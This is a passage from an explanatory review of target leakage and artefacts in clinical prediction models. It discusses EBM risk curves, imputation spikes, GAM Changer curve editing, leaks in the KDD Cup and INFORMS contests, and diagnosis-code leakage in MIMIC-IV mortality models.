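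One of their pneumonia examples fits that explanation poorly. Risk jumps as systolic blood pressure falls below 80, which they take as a sign that doctors followed a threshold. But an effective treatment started below 80 should lower risk there. The jump could come from treatment that does harm because it starts too early, which the simulations allow for, or from rounded readings or a real danger at very low pressure.

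The intensive care data allow a better check, because MIMIC-IV records treatments. The paper discusses four curves in detail:

| Measurement | Pattern in the risk of death | Change across the MIMIC versions | Treatment check in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then level to 100 | Much weaker in recent data | None reported |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains | None reported |
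| Sodium | Falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three | Staff gave water and electrolytes more often |
| Creatinine | Highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III | Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and 6 mg/dL |

The sodium and creatinine curves therefore have some support from outside the model, while the treatment explanation for the other two curves remains a guess. The sodium check is weaker than it looks because doctors give water to treat high sodium, so water use would rise in that range even if it saved no lives.

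Predicted risk peaks at a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL, which is also a cut-off in APACHE II and SOFA, two scores that intensive care units use to rate severity. This is consistent with a treatment threshold. But dialysis first becomes more common at 3 mg/dL, near the peak in risk, and only the second increase in its use, at 6 mg/dL, coincides with falling risk. Very high creatinine is also common in people on long-term dialysis, who may be in intensive care for something less deadly than sudden kidney failure. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that prospective studies would be needed to establish cause and effect.

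Their inputs could also contain leakage, because the pneumonia measurements again come from the first 48 hours in hospital, and the paper describes the MIMIC data without giving a time window.

### Spikes where values were missing

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest recording artefact, in a model predicting intensive care deaths trained on MIMIC-II. One input was the P/F ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A low ratio means poor lung function, so risk should fall steadily as the ratio rises. Instead, the model's risk curve had a deep, narrow dip at about 323.

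The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and someone had filled every blank with the average of the recorded values, 323.6. The count of missing values and the average come from the data, so this cause is confirmed. Chen and colleagues add that doctors often skip the measurement when a quick fingertip check suggests good circulation of oxygen, which would explain why patients without the measurement did well. They don't report testing this second explanation.

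The dip barely affects the model's measured accuracy, because most patients at 323 are low risk. But a new patient whose true ratio is 323 has impaired lungs and would get the same low score. Editing the curve can't fix this, because both groups are at the same point on it. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, and retraining the model.

The missing heart rates in the pneumonia data are easier to repair because the database stored them as zero, well away from any real reading. The EBM adds 0.22 to the risk score between 38 and 125 beats a minute, where it has no patients, and subtracts 0.04 at zero. Chen and colleagues assume that most of the zeros stood for normal readings, so they change the score in the empty range to match the score at zero. This lowers the predicted odds of death for a patient with a normal heart rate by about 23%.

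The researchers also built a program to detect when filling in missing values with the average distorts a feature's curve. Filling them in this way leaves the average unchanged, so the program can look for distortion there. It measures how sharply each part of every curve bends, marks about the most extreme 5%, and flags a feature if one of the marked parts includes its average. In MIMIC-II, it flagged four of the 13 continuous features, including heart rate, where the researchers had missed a spike when inspecting the curve by eye. It flagged none of the features without missing values, which is some evidence that it avoids false alarms but doesn't show how many distortions it would miss.

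Chen and colleagues also tried two more sophisticated methods, which estimate a missing value from the patient's other data. Both produced P/F ratios well below 1,000, the level the paper treats as healthy. This made patients with truly low ratios look safer than they were, over a wider range of ratios than when blanks were filled with the simple average. The size of this error is uncertain because healthy lungs normally give a ratio of roughly 400 to 500, so recorded values near 1,000 may be mistakes.

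An EBM can also help explain why values are missing. Chen and colleagues trained one for each incomplete feature to predict whether its value was absent. For sodium, the AUROC was about 0.98, and the strongest predictor was whether bilirubin was also missing. Laboratories offer a large panel that includes both tests and a basic panel that includes only sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result almost always has a sodium result. Another curve suggested that doctors ordered the urea test less often for patients with a normal temperature, which is plausible but, unlike the link between sodium and bilirubin, unconfirmed.

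The same paper proposes a test of whether values are missing purely by chance. If they are, patients with missing values should be at average risk, so the curve should be close to zero at the code for missing values. The test divides the curve's height there by its standard error. In simulated data, it detected gaps that were not due to chance in 89% to 91% of datasets, while an older method, Little's test, detected all of them. The new test raised fewer false alarms when 20% or 30% of values were missing, but the rate for Little's test stayed near the 5% its threshold allows.

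Some recording habits are not obvious from a curve. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) describes one that affects the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15. Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient and should record that, but some enter 3 and others enter 15. Both are valid scores, so a histogram shows no impossible values, and recognizing the problem requires knowing how staff document care. Units also differ in their habits and may change them, so a model can learn one unit's practice and predict poorly for patients in another.

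### Flaws planted in EBMs

In real hospital data, nobody knows how many flaws an auditor has overlooked, so *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted known flaws in prediction models. A language model then searched for the flaws by submitting patient data to each model and examining only the outputs. In one EBM, the researchers reversed the effect of age on the risk of death. In another, they reversed the effect of weakness in the leg or foot on death or dependency. A third flaw made systolic pressure above 179 lower the log-odds of death by 1. The language model found all three flaws in each of three runs.

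These three flaws were large, changing the predictions for 96%, 75% and 28% of training patients by an average of at least 1 on the log-odds scale. The language model never found a fourth, smaller flaw in a logistic regression, but an audit script did. This flaw was a reversed effect that changed 18% of predictions by an average of 0.58. All four flaws are wrong effects rather than target leaks. By contrast, an EBM study of heart-attack screening from the same year included later diagnoses among its inputs.

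### Editing curves with GAM Changer

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* mentions, as an advantage of choosing EBMs, that a developer can delete a whole curve. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, described in *Interpretability, Then What?*, so that clinicians without programming experience could make finer changes. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it or force it to rise or fall steadily. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy overall and for the patients affected. It also records every edit so that others can review or reverse it.

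A physician on the team used it on a sepsis model trained on 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model used seven measurements and 83 keywords from the reason for the visit, and reached an AUROC of 0.865. The physician removed a peak in predicted risk at 96°F, because 95°F should be at least as dangerous, and flattened a dip between 103°F and 104°F. The team suspected the dip was a treatment effect, because doctors may have given these children fever medicine and waited to see whether it worked. The physician also raised the predicted risk for unusually low blood pressure. Many of those readings were probably errors, but the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case.

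Wang and colleagues do not describe checking the fever explanation against the children's records. The check matters because the model was trained to predict whether a child received sepsis treatment. If doctors did treat fewer children at 103°F, the dip was an accurate prediction of treatment and was misleading only as an estimate of which children had sepsis.

The team also edited the pneumonia model's age curve, which fell sharply after 100 to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop might be a quirk of a very small group, or unusually robust people may survive to that age. The team did not establish which, and raised the risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, the edit affected 28 and caused two more errors, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The team can't use this change in accuracy to judge whether the edit was right, because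 the test records reflect the same hospital care as the old curve.

### The same pattern in correlated curves

Editing one curve may leave much of a treatment effect in the model. Suppose better treatment lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 for patients with severe kidney failure. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both rise in these patients, so an EBM might put −0.4 in the creatinine curve and −0.2 in the blood urea nitrogen curve. A clinician who flattens the creatinine curve removes only two thirds of the effect. The blood urea nitrogen curve may look normal, because a rise for other reasons can hide a reduction of 0.2.

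Such sharing is likely because EBM training visits the features in turn and divides information among their curves. Lengerich and colleagues consider this a strength because it helps keep hidden effects visible. It also means a clinician may have to find and edit several curves.

In his slides, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features during training, let the model become "as biased as it can be", and only then edit or delete those features' curves. This avoids the main weakness of dropping a feature before training, but the feature's own curve may not contain the whole effect.

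When a user selects part of a curve, GAM Changer ranks the other features by how differently they are distributed among the affected patients. For the pneumonia patients over 100, it showed that most were women. A user could inspect the curves of the highest-ranked features, but the ranking doesn't show whether those curves contain part of the effect the user wants to remove.

One of seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model relied on this kind of overlap. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, probably because they had little experience of borrowing. The participant raised these applicants' scores and explained that other variables, such as the number of open accounts, would still account for inexperience. That was acceptable for simplifying the curve, but the edit would have failed if a lender had wanted to stop the model from penalizing inexperience.

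## Leaks that developers found in their own models

The audits of hospital EBMs reported no target leaks, but developers have sometimes described a leak in a model of their own. The most detailed accounts date from 2008 and 2009, before SHAP existed. Those developers found the leaks while exploring the data. In a few later cases, developers suspected a leak because of an importance score. One search of PubMed and one of a large preprint server found a single clear clinical example, but two searches are too few to show that such cases are rare. Developers who remove a leak before publication also have little reason to write about it.

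### Patient numbers that predicted breast cancer

In 2008, Siemens Medical Solutions ran the KDD Cup, a yearly data mining contest, on mammograms from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images, 623 of them cancerous, and described each spot with 117 numbers whose meaning the contestants did not know. One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The other was to submit the longest possible list of healthy patients, and contestants were disqualified if the list included even one patient with cancer.

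The winners, most of them from IBM, discovered that the patient numbers predicted cancer. As Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, report, the numbers fell into separate ranges with very different cancer rates:

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
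| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so the team gave its models the range as an extra input. The ranking task's score was the area under a curve that plots the share of cancer patients detected against the number of false alarms per image. Only the part from 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms counted, so a perfect score was 0.1. On the team's own test split, a linear model scored 0.0834 without the range and 0.0882 with it, which means it detected an average of about 83% of the cancer patients without the range and 88% with it.

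The range made far more difference to the list of healthy patients. Without it, the team's models typically put a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so names, but adding it moved the first such patient to around position 1,100. The team submitted 1,020 names and attributed its huge lead over the next best entry to the leak.

Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, attribute the discovery to exploratory data analysis, looking through the data with few preconceptions. They show a plot of patient numbers against a model's scores, with the cancerous spots in black. In a later interview on the Data Skeptic podcast, *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich recalled noticing "quite accidentally" that the model improved when the team added the patient number. She remembered an improvement of about 30%, but the published scores for the ranking task rose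 by 6%, so the interview is less reliable on the details. The two accounts are still compatible, because the team must already have had a model when it drew the plot.

Adding a column and checking how the score changes is a crude test of feature importance. It worked here because the team tried a column that most developers would have dropped as meaningless. SHAP would not have helped a developer who had dropped the column, because it only scores a model's inputs.

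The leak would have remained even without the patient number. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the organizers had combined data from different hospitals or machines, in which case the images might differ. To test this, they tried to predict the range each patient's number fell in from the 117 features, using only the spots that were not cancerous because cancer alone would have revealed the range. The AUROC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest, so a model could partly infer where a patient's data came from and therefore how common cancer was there. The team concluded that the leak had probably inflated every contestant's results.

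The organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. The test does not depend on which explanation is right. A SHAP plot of a model trained without the patient number would show only the contributions of 117 unexplained measurements, any of which might be a real sign of cancer.

Rosset and colleagues add that the patient number can be a legitimate input. If the ranges stood for regions with different cancer rates, a model meant for those regions could fairly use them. The number is a leak if having cancer affected which range a patient ended up in, which they thought was the case here.

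### Diagnosis fields emptied by a clean-up

The same team won another 2008 contest, run by the data mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The task was to identify hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia caught in hospital. The organizers deleted the pneumonia codes, because these were the answer, but left the rest of each record unchanged. A patient who had only pneumonia codes therefore had no codes left. In the test data, any record marked as concerning a medical condition but with all four diagnosis fields empty was certain to be a pneumonia case.

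The team's analysis suggested that this leak alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly higher than the runner-up's full model at 0.83. The winning model scored 0.88.

Exploratory analysis revealed this leak too, but Rosset and colleagues point out that the models' scores could also have revealed it. In one experiment, a logistic regression that treated the number of diagnosis codes as a numeric variable had an AUROC of 0.80. Treating each possible count as a separate category raised the AUROC to 0.88. Such a small change should not help that much. It did because separate categories let the model single out patients with no codes, which it could not do with a straight line.

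A glass-box model would probably have exposed this leak. Its shape function for the number of codes would have been high at zero, even though one would expect patients with no codes to be the healthiest.

Developers can also exploit such a leak without knowing it. The team used software that automatically built features from the linked hospital tables, and its model reached 0.88 even without the feature the team had designed by hand to capture the leak. The team concluded that the automatic features had probably captured the leak in another form. A developer who checked the importance of those features would have seen summaries of diagnoses and drugs, but no column representing the deleted codes.

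In her interview, Perlich described a similar case from research at Amazon. A model predicted who would buy jewelry from what customers had spent on other products, and it rated those who had spent nothing on them as the most likely buyers. Everyone in the database had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewelry. Like the pattern with the empty diagnosis fields, this one is absurd enough to make any reader suspicious.

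### Company websites that mentioned the product

Several members of the team had also worked on a model at IBM that predicted which companies would buy a particular IBM product. Its inputs were a company's general characteristics and its dealings with IBM up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006. The outcome was whether the company bought the product during a later period, such as the following year. The inputs all predated the outcome until the developers added text from the companies' websites.

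The website text appeared to improve the model considerably. But the developers had only the current version of each site, not the version from the end of 2006. They found that many sites mentioned IBM products the companies had bought, such as the WebSphere software. A company that bought WebSphere in 2007 might well have mentioned it on its site afterwards, and a model would then use that mention to predict the purchase.

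*Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (Upendra, Dorais and colleagues, 2026) retells the case, citing *Leakage in data mining*, and describes the websites as archived. In Rosset and colleagues' first-hand account, however, the problem was the lack of an archive. Copies saved at the end of 2006 would have been legitimate inputs.

SHAP would probably have ranked the word "WebSphere" highly, but a company that writes about a product might be about to buy it, so the developer would still have to check when the page was saved. The IBM developers deleted the obvious product names by hand and warned that subtler leakage might remain. For example, a job advertisement for someone to run the new software would reveal the purchase without naming the product.

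### A bank's count of its customers' products

In one industrial case, a feature's importance made a developer suspicious, but the leak got through anyway. Colin Priest, a vice president at the software company DataRobot, describes the case in the company's *Data Science Fails* (2019). His team was helping a bank sell insurance to its existing customers and wanted to predict who would respond to a marketing campaign. One input was meant to be the number of products each customer had bought before each past campaign began. The team had no direct access to the bank's data, so it wrote a specification and the IT department supplied the table.

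The model predicted ten times the response rate of earlier campaigns. The data scientist who had built it was suspicious because much of its predictive power came from the product count. The IT department assured the team that it had used the correct definition, and the campaign went ahead. The response rate was lower than in the past.

The investigation that followed showed that the IT department had supplied current counts because it found the historical ones too difficult to work out. The current counts included any insurance the customer had bought in response to a past campaign. A customer with a count of one had only the product that made them a customer, so they could not have responded.

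The suspicion was correct and came early enough to prevent the failure, but the team tested it only by asking the people who had made the mistake. It would have been better to compare the counts for a few customers who had bought insurance during a past campaign with the dates of their purchases. Priest does not say how the data scientist measured the feature's importance or how large it was. He was also writing for a company that sells software to detect leaks, although the story does not make his own team look good.

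### Chest examination notes in a model for children

The clearest clinical case of a leak found with SHAP comes from Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*. They used the records of 1,121 children at an Indian hospital to distinguish wheeze, upper respiratory infection, bronchopneumonia and bronchitis. The inputs included doctors' written notes, so they first replaced the names of these diagnoses in the notes with a neutral placeholder.

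The researchers then trained a random forest and averaged the absolute SHAP values of its features. The notes from the respiratory examination had unusually high importance. The researchers read those notes, found phrases such as "wheeze present" and "bronchial breath sounds", and removed the whole column. Without it, a random forest classified 86% of the test patients correctly, and the highest AUROC, from another type of tree model, was 0.97.

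SHAP was useful here because it showed the researchers which of 44 columns to read. It is unclear why "wheeze present" was still in the text, since "wheeze" was one of the words they meant to replace. Either the replacement missed some entries or the phrase comes from the original notes.

It is also debatable whether the column leaked. Doctors listen to a child's chest before they make a diagnosis, so a model that runs after the examination could legitimately use their notes on what they heard. The notes are an outcome proxy because one of the four diagnoses is wheeze, but they are a leak only if the model has to run before the examination. By removing them, the researchers may have made the model's task harder than the doctor's.

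The same paper contains a possible leak that an importance ranking would probably not show. As printed, its formula for filling in a missing measurement uses the average among patients with the same diagnosis. Applying the formula to a test patient would require the patient's diagnosis, and the filled-in values would then reveal that diagnosis to the model. The surrounding text describes ordinary averages calculated from the training data, so the formula may be a misprint.

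If the software did follow the formula, the leak would be spread across ordinary measurements. The paper lists serum bicarbonate among the clinically relevant predictors that SHAP identified, and a high rank for a blood test would not be surprising. A plot of the SHAP values against the bicarbonate readings would be more informative, because it might show patients clustered at four exact values, one for each diagnosis, much as the missing P/F ratios in MIMIC-II were all at a single value.

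### Outcomes calculated from the inputs

Sometimes developers create the leak when they define the outcome. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) describes such a leak in the first release of its own water-quality dataset. The developers had labelled the quality of each record by applying thresholds to eight columns, and then used the same eight columns to predict the label. Another 20 inputs were distorted copies of four of those columns.

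A random forest reached a macro-F1 of 0.99. Macro-F1 averages a score for each class, based on its missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. SHAP attributed 99.7% of the importance to the columns that defined the label and their copies, but the model had almost nothing else to use, so a high percentage was inevitable. Stronger evidence of a leak comes from the labelling rule and from a test in which a single decision tree recovered the label from the eight columns with 99.5% accuracy.

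The gap between model types was another clue. Logistic regression scored 0.80 because it cannot represent a sharp threshold, while both tree-based models scored above 0.99. The pneumonia contest showed a similar gap between the two ways of treating the number of codes. Such a gap can mean that the more flexible model has found a rule that someone used to create the data. It can also mean that the problem is complicated, which is how developers often interpret it and how Neji and colleagues had interpreted it earlier.

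Removing the 20 copies lowered the random forest's score only from 0.996 to 0.987. Removing the eight original columns as well would have left no legitimate inputs, so the researchers stopped trying to predict this label and set new tasks, such as detecting simulated cyberattacks on the sensors. No model classified attacks better than one that always predicted "normal".

The first release also had contamination between training and test data. The sensors took a reading every second or two, so a random split put almost identical readings on both sides. In the current release, a random forest with the eight columns scored 0.976 on the old label with a random split, but 0.341 when trained on the first part of the recording and tested on the last. SHAP would not have revealed this fault, because the fault lies in which rows are in the test set, not in which columns the model uses.

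In *SHAP-based interpretable machine learning for Parkinson's disease severity prediction*, the developers also changed the outcome after they identified possible leakage in their original analysis. The new definition leaves out the UPDRS, a standard rating scale for Parkinson's disease. It classifies a patient as severe if they meet at least three of five criteria, which cover movement, other symptoms, dopamine levels, voice and age. The paper's SHAP analysis came after this change and uses the new outcome. The change prevents leakage only if the model's inputs exclude the measurements behind the five criteria. Otherwise, the model could reconstruct the new definition, as it could have the old one.

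Developers can avoid this kind of leak without training a model. *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning* reports that its researchers examined the definition of the outcome and excluded its components from the predictors before they began. They stress that they did this on principle, not because of their results.

### Scores with and without a suspect feature

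Developers can also test a suspect feature by removing it and measuring the change in performance. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* used European injury records to predict whether a patient had a recorded history of self-harm. The researchers considered one input potentially circular because it described the immediate risk factor behind the injury, such as a psychiatric condition. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.765. The researchers concluded that the model did not depend critically on the feature and kept it in their main version.

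This test measures how much a feature improves the model's performance, but not whether the improvement is legitimate. A fall of 0.035 could come from losing a valid predictor or from closing a small leak. To tell which, the researchers would need to know whether staff recorded the risk factor before or after they learned the patient's history.

Comparing SHAP rankings helped more with a different problem in the same data. The main model counted patients with an unknown history as having none, and an "unspecified" risk factor was one of its ten most important features. When the researchers retrained the model on the 8,638 patients whose history was known, this feature dropped out of the top ten. They concluded that it had ranked so high largely because of how they had classified the unknown cases. Staff who left one part of a form incomplete probably often left the other part incomplete too.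 This is more a fault in the labels than a leak, but a single SHAP ranking would have shown only that the feature was important.

Very high scores can suggest leakage before anyone examines individual features. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports that four types of model for ovarian cancer risk had an AUROC of at least 0.9999 when they used every numeric column. The researchers considered this implausible and took it as strong evidence of leakage from administrative columns or from information recorded after the outcome. With a restricted panel of biomarkers, the AUROC was about 0.70. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the smaller panel may also leave out legitimate predictors.

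Perlich recommends deciding in advance how well a model could reasonably perform. In her interview, she said that an AUROC above 0.55 for predicting the stock market would mean something was wrong. She also described a model of advertising clicks that gave about 5% of people a click probability above 90%, which she considered impossible. This check works best when a leak is strong and the outcome is hard to predict. It would not have exposed the patient numbers in the breast cancer contest, because they raised the ranking score by only 6%.

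### Automatic warnings in modelling software

Companies that sell modelling software also warn their customers about leakage. Qlik's help page *Data leakage* gives the example of a model that predicts sales from a sales tax column, which is calculated from the sales. DataRobot advises developers to use tools that automatically detect potential leaks and, separately, to check which inputs matter most to the model.

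A tool can warn of leakage automatically by testing how well each column predicts the outcome by itself. This test would easily catch the sales tax column, and it would also catch the patient numbers in the KDD Cup data if the developer had left them in the table. Judging by the cancer rates in the four ranges of patient numbers, the range alone has an AUROC of about 0.95 for telling patients with cancer from those without.

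A test of single columns would miss weaker or rarer leaks. In the example of 1,000 admissions, the palliative-care code alone has an AUROC of 0.80, which a good legitimate predictor might also reach. If only five patients had such a code and all five were among the 100 who died, its AUROC would be 0.525. The test can also miss a leak that depends on a combination of columns. In the pneumonia contest, an empty set of diagnosis fields was conclusive only if another column showed that the record concerned a medical condition.

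Alternatively, a warning can be based on how much a trained model relies on each column, as measured by SHAP or a similar method. Upendra and colleagues point out that a correlation with the outcome can make a column suspicious but does not establish that the model uses it. Attribution addresses that question directly, and it can pick up combinations of columns. But when several columns carry the same leak, the attribution is split among them, so each may look unimportant. Removing the columns one at a time has a similar weakness.

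Neither kind of warning would have helped the bank much, because its data scientist had already identified the correct column. The team needed to know the date each product count referred to.

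## Discharge diagnosis codes in models that predict death in hospital

The table of diagnosis codes in MIMIC, the public database of patients at a Boston hospital, has no dates, so researchers can't use it to check when each diagnosis was made. Ramadan and colleagues tested how much those codes reveal about death in hospital by training models on the codes alone. The models almost perfectly separated patients who died from those who survived. The team also reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict events during a hospital stay, and found that 37 had used diagnosis codes from that same stay as inputs.

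### How coders turn a stay into a list of diagnoses

American hospitals bill for a stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Doctors write notes during the stay, and the codes come later. According to the documentation for the *diagnoses_icd* table in the newest version of the MIMIC database, trained staff read the signed notes to determine the diagnoses, and the hospital bills for them on discharge. The table's five columns give the patient, the stay, the code, the version of the ICD and the code's place in the list. If someone revised a code, the table holds only the final version.

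Billing rules also affect the order of the list. In MIMIC's example, sepsis must come second, after the microbe that caused it. A laboratory can take days to identify the microbe, so even the first code may contain information that nobody had on the day of admission.

Ramadan and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who arrives with abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. Early in the stay, the only diagnosis is unspecified abdominal pain. The final list of diagnoses also includes appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. A model that takes the final list as input therefore uses a record of the events that led to the death it is supposed to predict.

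### Why a present-on-admission flag does not solve the problem

Coders add a flag to most diagnoses on American hospital claims. "Y" means the patient already had the condition when the doctor ordered the admission, and "N" means it developed later. MIMIC's table does not include this flag, but developers using a hospital's own billing records may have it. Keeping only the codes marked "Y" looks like an easy way to remove the leak.

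But the flag records when a condition began, which may be days before anyone knew about it. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes, and there is no deadline by which a doctor must have identified the condition. In one example, a patient is admitted with pneumonia, and a few days later the doctor identifies the bacterium *Pseudomonas* as the cause. The coder marks that diagnosis "Y". A chronic disease also gets a "Y", even if doctors first diagnose it during the stay.

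Under these rules, the imaginary patient's appendicitis would get a "Y" because it caused the pain on arrival. The septic shock and the cardiac arrest would get an "N". Keeping only the "Y" codes would therefore reduce the leak by removing the two codes that reveal most about the death, but some leakage would remain because doctors diagnosed the appendicitis after admission.

The same code can also be a leak for one patient and a fair input for another. A model that runs on arrival may use a cardiac arrest that happened at home, because emergency staff already know about it, but not one that happened on the fourth day in hospital. A present-on-admission flag would separate these two patients, but MIMIC's diagnosis table gives both the same code without the flag.

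Some codes have no flag because the CDC guidelines exempt codes that describe the circumstances of care, or other factors in a patient's health, rather than a current disease or injury. RACmonitor's *Z Codes* reports that the code for palliative care joined the exempt list in October 2021. A developer who deletes every code marked "N" from later records will therefore keep the palliative-care code, because its flag is blank. This change came after the years that Ramadan and colleagues studied, but it affects similar models built on recent claims.

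Like the codes, the flag exists for billing. According to the *Coding* page of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, for certain complications that patients can acquire in hospital, Medicare pays the higher rate if the flag is "Y" but not if it is "N".

Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on the time when the hospital's system stored each piece of information, because documentation lags behind events and other timestamps can be misleading. A developer could also use only codes from earlier admissions, after checking that nobody edited them later in a payment dispute with an insurer. Another option is the problem list, which doctors keep of a patient's conditions during care, if its entries have timestamps. MIMIC includes neither the list's codes nor its timestamps.

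### Models trained on codes alone

The study used MIMIC-IV data on 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019. Patients died in 8,417 of these admissions (2.0%), but the abstract gives the number of patients who died as 8,573. The two numbers should match, because a patient can die only once. The article does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the results.

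In October 2015, nearly eight years into the period, American hospitals switched from the ninth version of the ICD to the tenth, which is more detailed. The researchers converted the newer codes into the older ones. They then removed codes that hardly varied, meaning those present in fewer than about one admission in 10,000, and codes that nearly duplicated others. They left out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs to isolate what the codes contribute.

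They trained three kinds of model on 70% of the admissions, adjusted the settings on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. The AUROCs on the test set were:

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.976 | 0.973 to 0.980 |
| Random forest | 0.971 | 0.967 to 0.974 |
| XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.968 to 0.977 |

XGBoost, like LogitBoost in the pneumonia comparison, adds up many small decision trees. It did no better than logistic regression here, so the codes predict death without complicated combinations of them. Ramadan and colleagues note that these scores are higher than those of published models that also used many other parts of the patient record.

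Ramadan and colleagues split the admissions by date, but MIMIC-IV's creators had shifted each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy. PhysioNet, which distributes the database, warns that two patients admitted in the same shifted year may have been admitted in different real years. The database also gives an approximate real period for each patient, but the researchers don't mention using it. Their split may therefore have been closer to a random split by patient than to a test on later years. This makes little difference to their argument, since the test set would contain the finished codes either way.

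A more important limit is that the study has no comparison model without the leak. Some of the codes are for cancer, kidney disease and other conditions that doctors knew about on arrival, and these predict death legitimately. The AUROC of 0.976 reflects both these codes and the leaked ones. A second model trained only on codes from earlier admissions would have given some idea of how much the leak added. Patients in the study had an average of 2.3 admissions each, so this would have been possible for many of them. This comparison would still overstate the leak, because it would also remove codes for new conditions that were obvious on arrival, such as a broken hip.

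### Three rankings of the same codes

Ramadan and colleagues ranked the codes in each model by a different measure, using odds ratios for the logistic regression. Palliative care had an odds ratio of 98, so adding this code multiplies the patient's odds of death by 98 if all the other codes stay the same. If the risk based on those other codes is 2%, the palliative-care code raises it to about 67%.

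For the random forest they used Gini importance. When a decision tree splits patients by whether they have a code, the two resulting groups should be less mixed between deaths and survivals than the original group. Gini importance adds up these reductions in mixing, giving more weight to splits that involve more patients. For XGBoost they used gain, which measures how much the splits on a code reduce the model's error. By default, gain is usually an average per split, so a code that the model uses only once or twice can rank high.

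The three top-20 lists are quite different:

| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio, with rank | Random forest rank | XGBoost rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural hemorrhage with deep coma | 390 (1st) | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 (2nd) | 12th | 3rd |
| Brain death | 113 (3rd) | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
| Palliative care | 98 (4th) | 1st | 4th |
| Transient visual loss | 96 (5th) | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
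| Do-not-resuscitate status | Not in top 20 | 2nd | 1st |
| Acute respiratory failure | Not in top 20 | 4th | 2nd |
| Superficial injury of the cornea | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 | 17th |

Only palliative care, cardiac arrest and bleeding within the brain appear in all three lists. Brain death, the most blatant leak in the data, is missing from both tree models' lists, probably because few patients have the code. Its odds ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 948, compared with 83 to 116 for palliative care.

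An odds ratio of 113 is also surprisingly low for brain death. If every patient with the code had died, the ratio estimated by ordinary logistic regression would have tended towards infinity. Either the fitting procedure limited the estimate or the records list some of these patients as survivors. The article does not discuss which explanation is correct.

The do-not-resuscitate code has the opposite pattern. It ranks first or second in the tree models, but its odds ratio must be below 21 because it is not on the logistic regression's list. Many patients with this code probably also have the palliative-care code, so the regression divides the effect between the two. A developer who looked only at the odds ratios might delete palliative care, brain death and cardiac arrest but keep the do-not-resuscitate code, which could give the model much of the same information.

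The researchers list the SHAP package among their software but report no SHAP values. A chart of average SHAP values would probably have left out brain death as well, because so few patients have the code.

### Codes that nobody would suspect

Brain death clearly should not be an input to a model that forecasts death, but other codes near the top are harder to judge. Septic shock ranks third in the random forest, and some patients already have it when they arrive. Physical restraint ranks tenth, and its code may record something staff did during the stay. A code for a procedure not done because of the patient's decision ranks 13th in XGBoost. It could mean that a dying patient refused further surgery, or that someone declined a minor operation and went home.

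Other codes have no obvious connection with death. In the logistic regression, transient visual loss has an odds ratio of 96 and acute sinusitis has one of 37. Ramadan and colleagues describe these as rare diagnoses and symptoms that happened to be more common among the patients who died. The conversion from newer to older codes could have contributed to these odds ratios, since several newer codes can map to one older code, but they do not examine this.

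The researchers single out superficial injury of the cornea, a scratch on the front of the eye. They suggest that clinicians document such a minor problem only when a patient is fairly stable, so the code would be a sign of low risk. If they are right, a doctor reading the list for medical sense would probably miss this leak. The decision to record the injury predicts survival, even though the injury itself has nothing to do with it, and the finished list reflects how the whole stay went.

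The ranking can't confirm this explanation, because gain doesn't show whether a code raises or lowers the predicted risk. Corneal injury can also happen to heavily sedated patients whose eyes don't close properly, so the code could instead be a sign of severe illness. A SHAP summary plot would show the direction of the effect, as would a count of deaths among patients with the code.

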